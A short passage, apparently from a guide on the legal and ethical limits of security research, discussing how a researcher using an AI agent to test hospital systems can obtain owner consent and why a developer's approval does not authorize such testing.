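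The researcher in case 4 can solve most of the legal problem by asking the hospitals for permission first. That could take several hundred requests, but a hospital group could sign for every system it controls. CISA already offers free scanning to organizations that sign up and list their internet addresses, so consent can work on a large scale. The researcher would also need permission from any hosting company whose rules require it, and would have to restrict the agent to the agreed addresses.

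The AI developer's permission is separate from the system owner's. A developer might approve the researcher's use of its model for security work and promise not to close the account, but that approval does not authorize the researcher to test any hospital's login page.

Asking for permission makes the study less reliable, because hospitals with poor security may be the most likely to refuse. If 200 of 300 hospitals agree and the agent finds serious flaws at 20 of them, the researcher cannot assume that the other 100 have the same 10% rate. Even so, the researcher should not let the agent try passwords at the hospitals that did not agree just to complete the sample.
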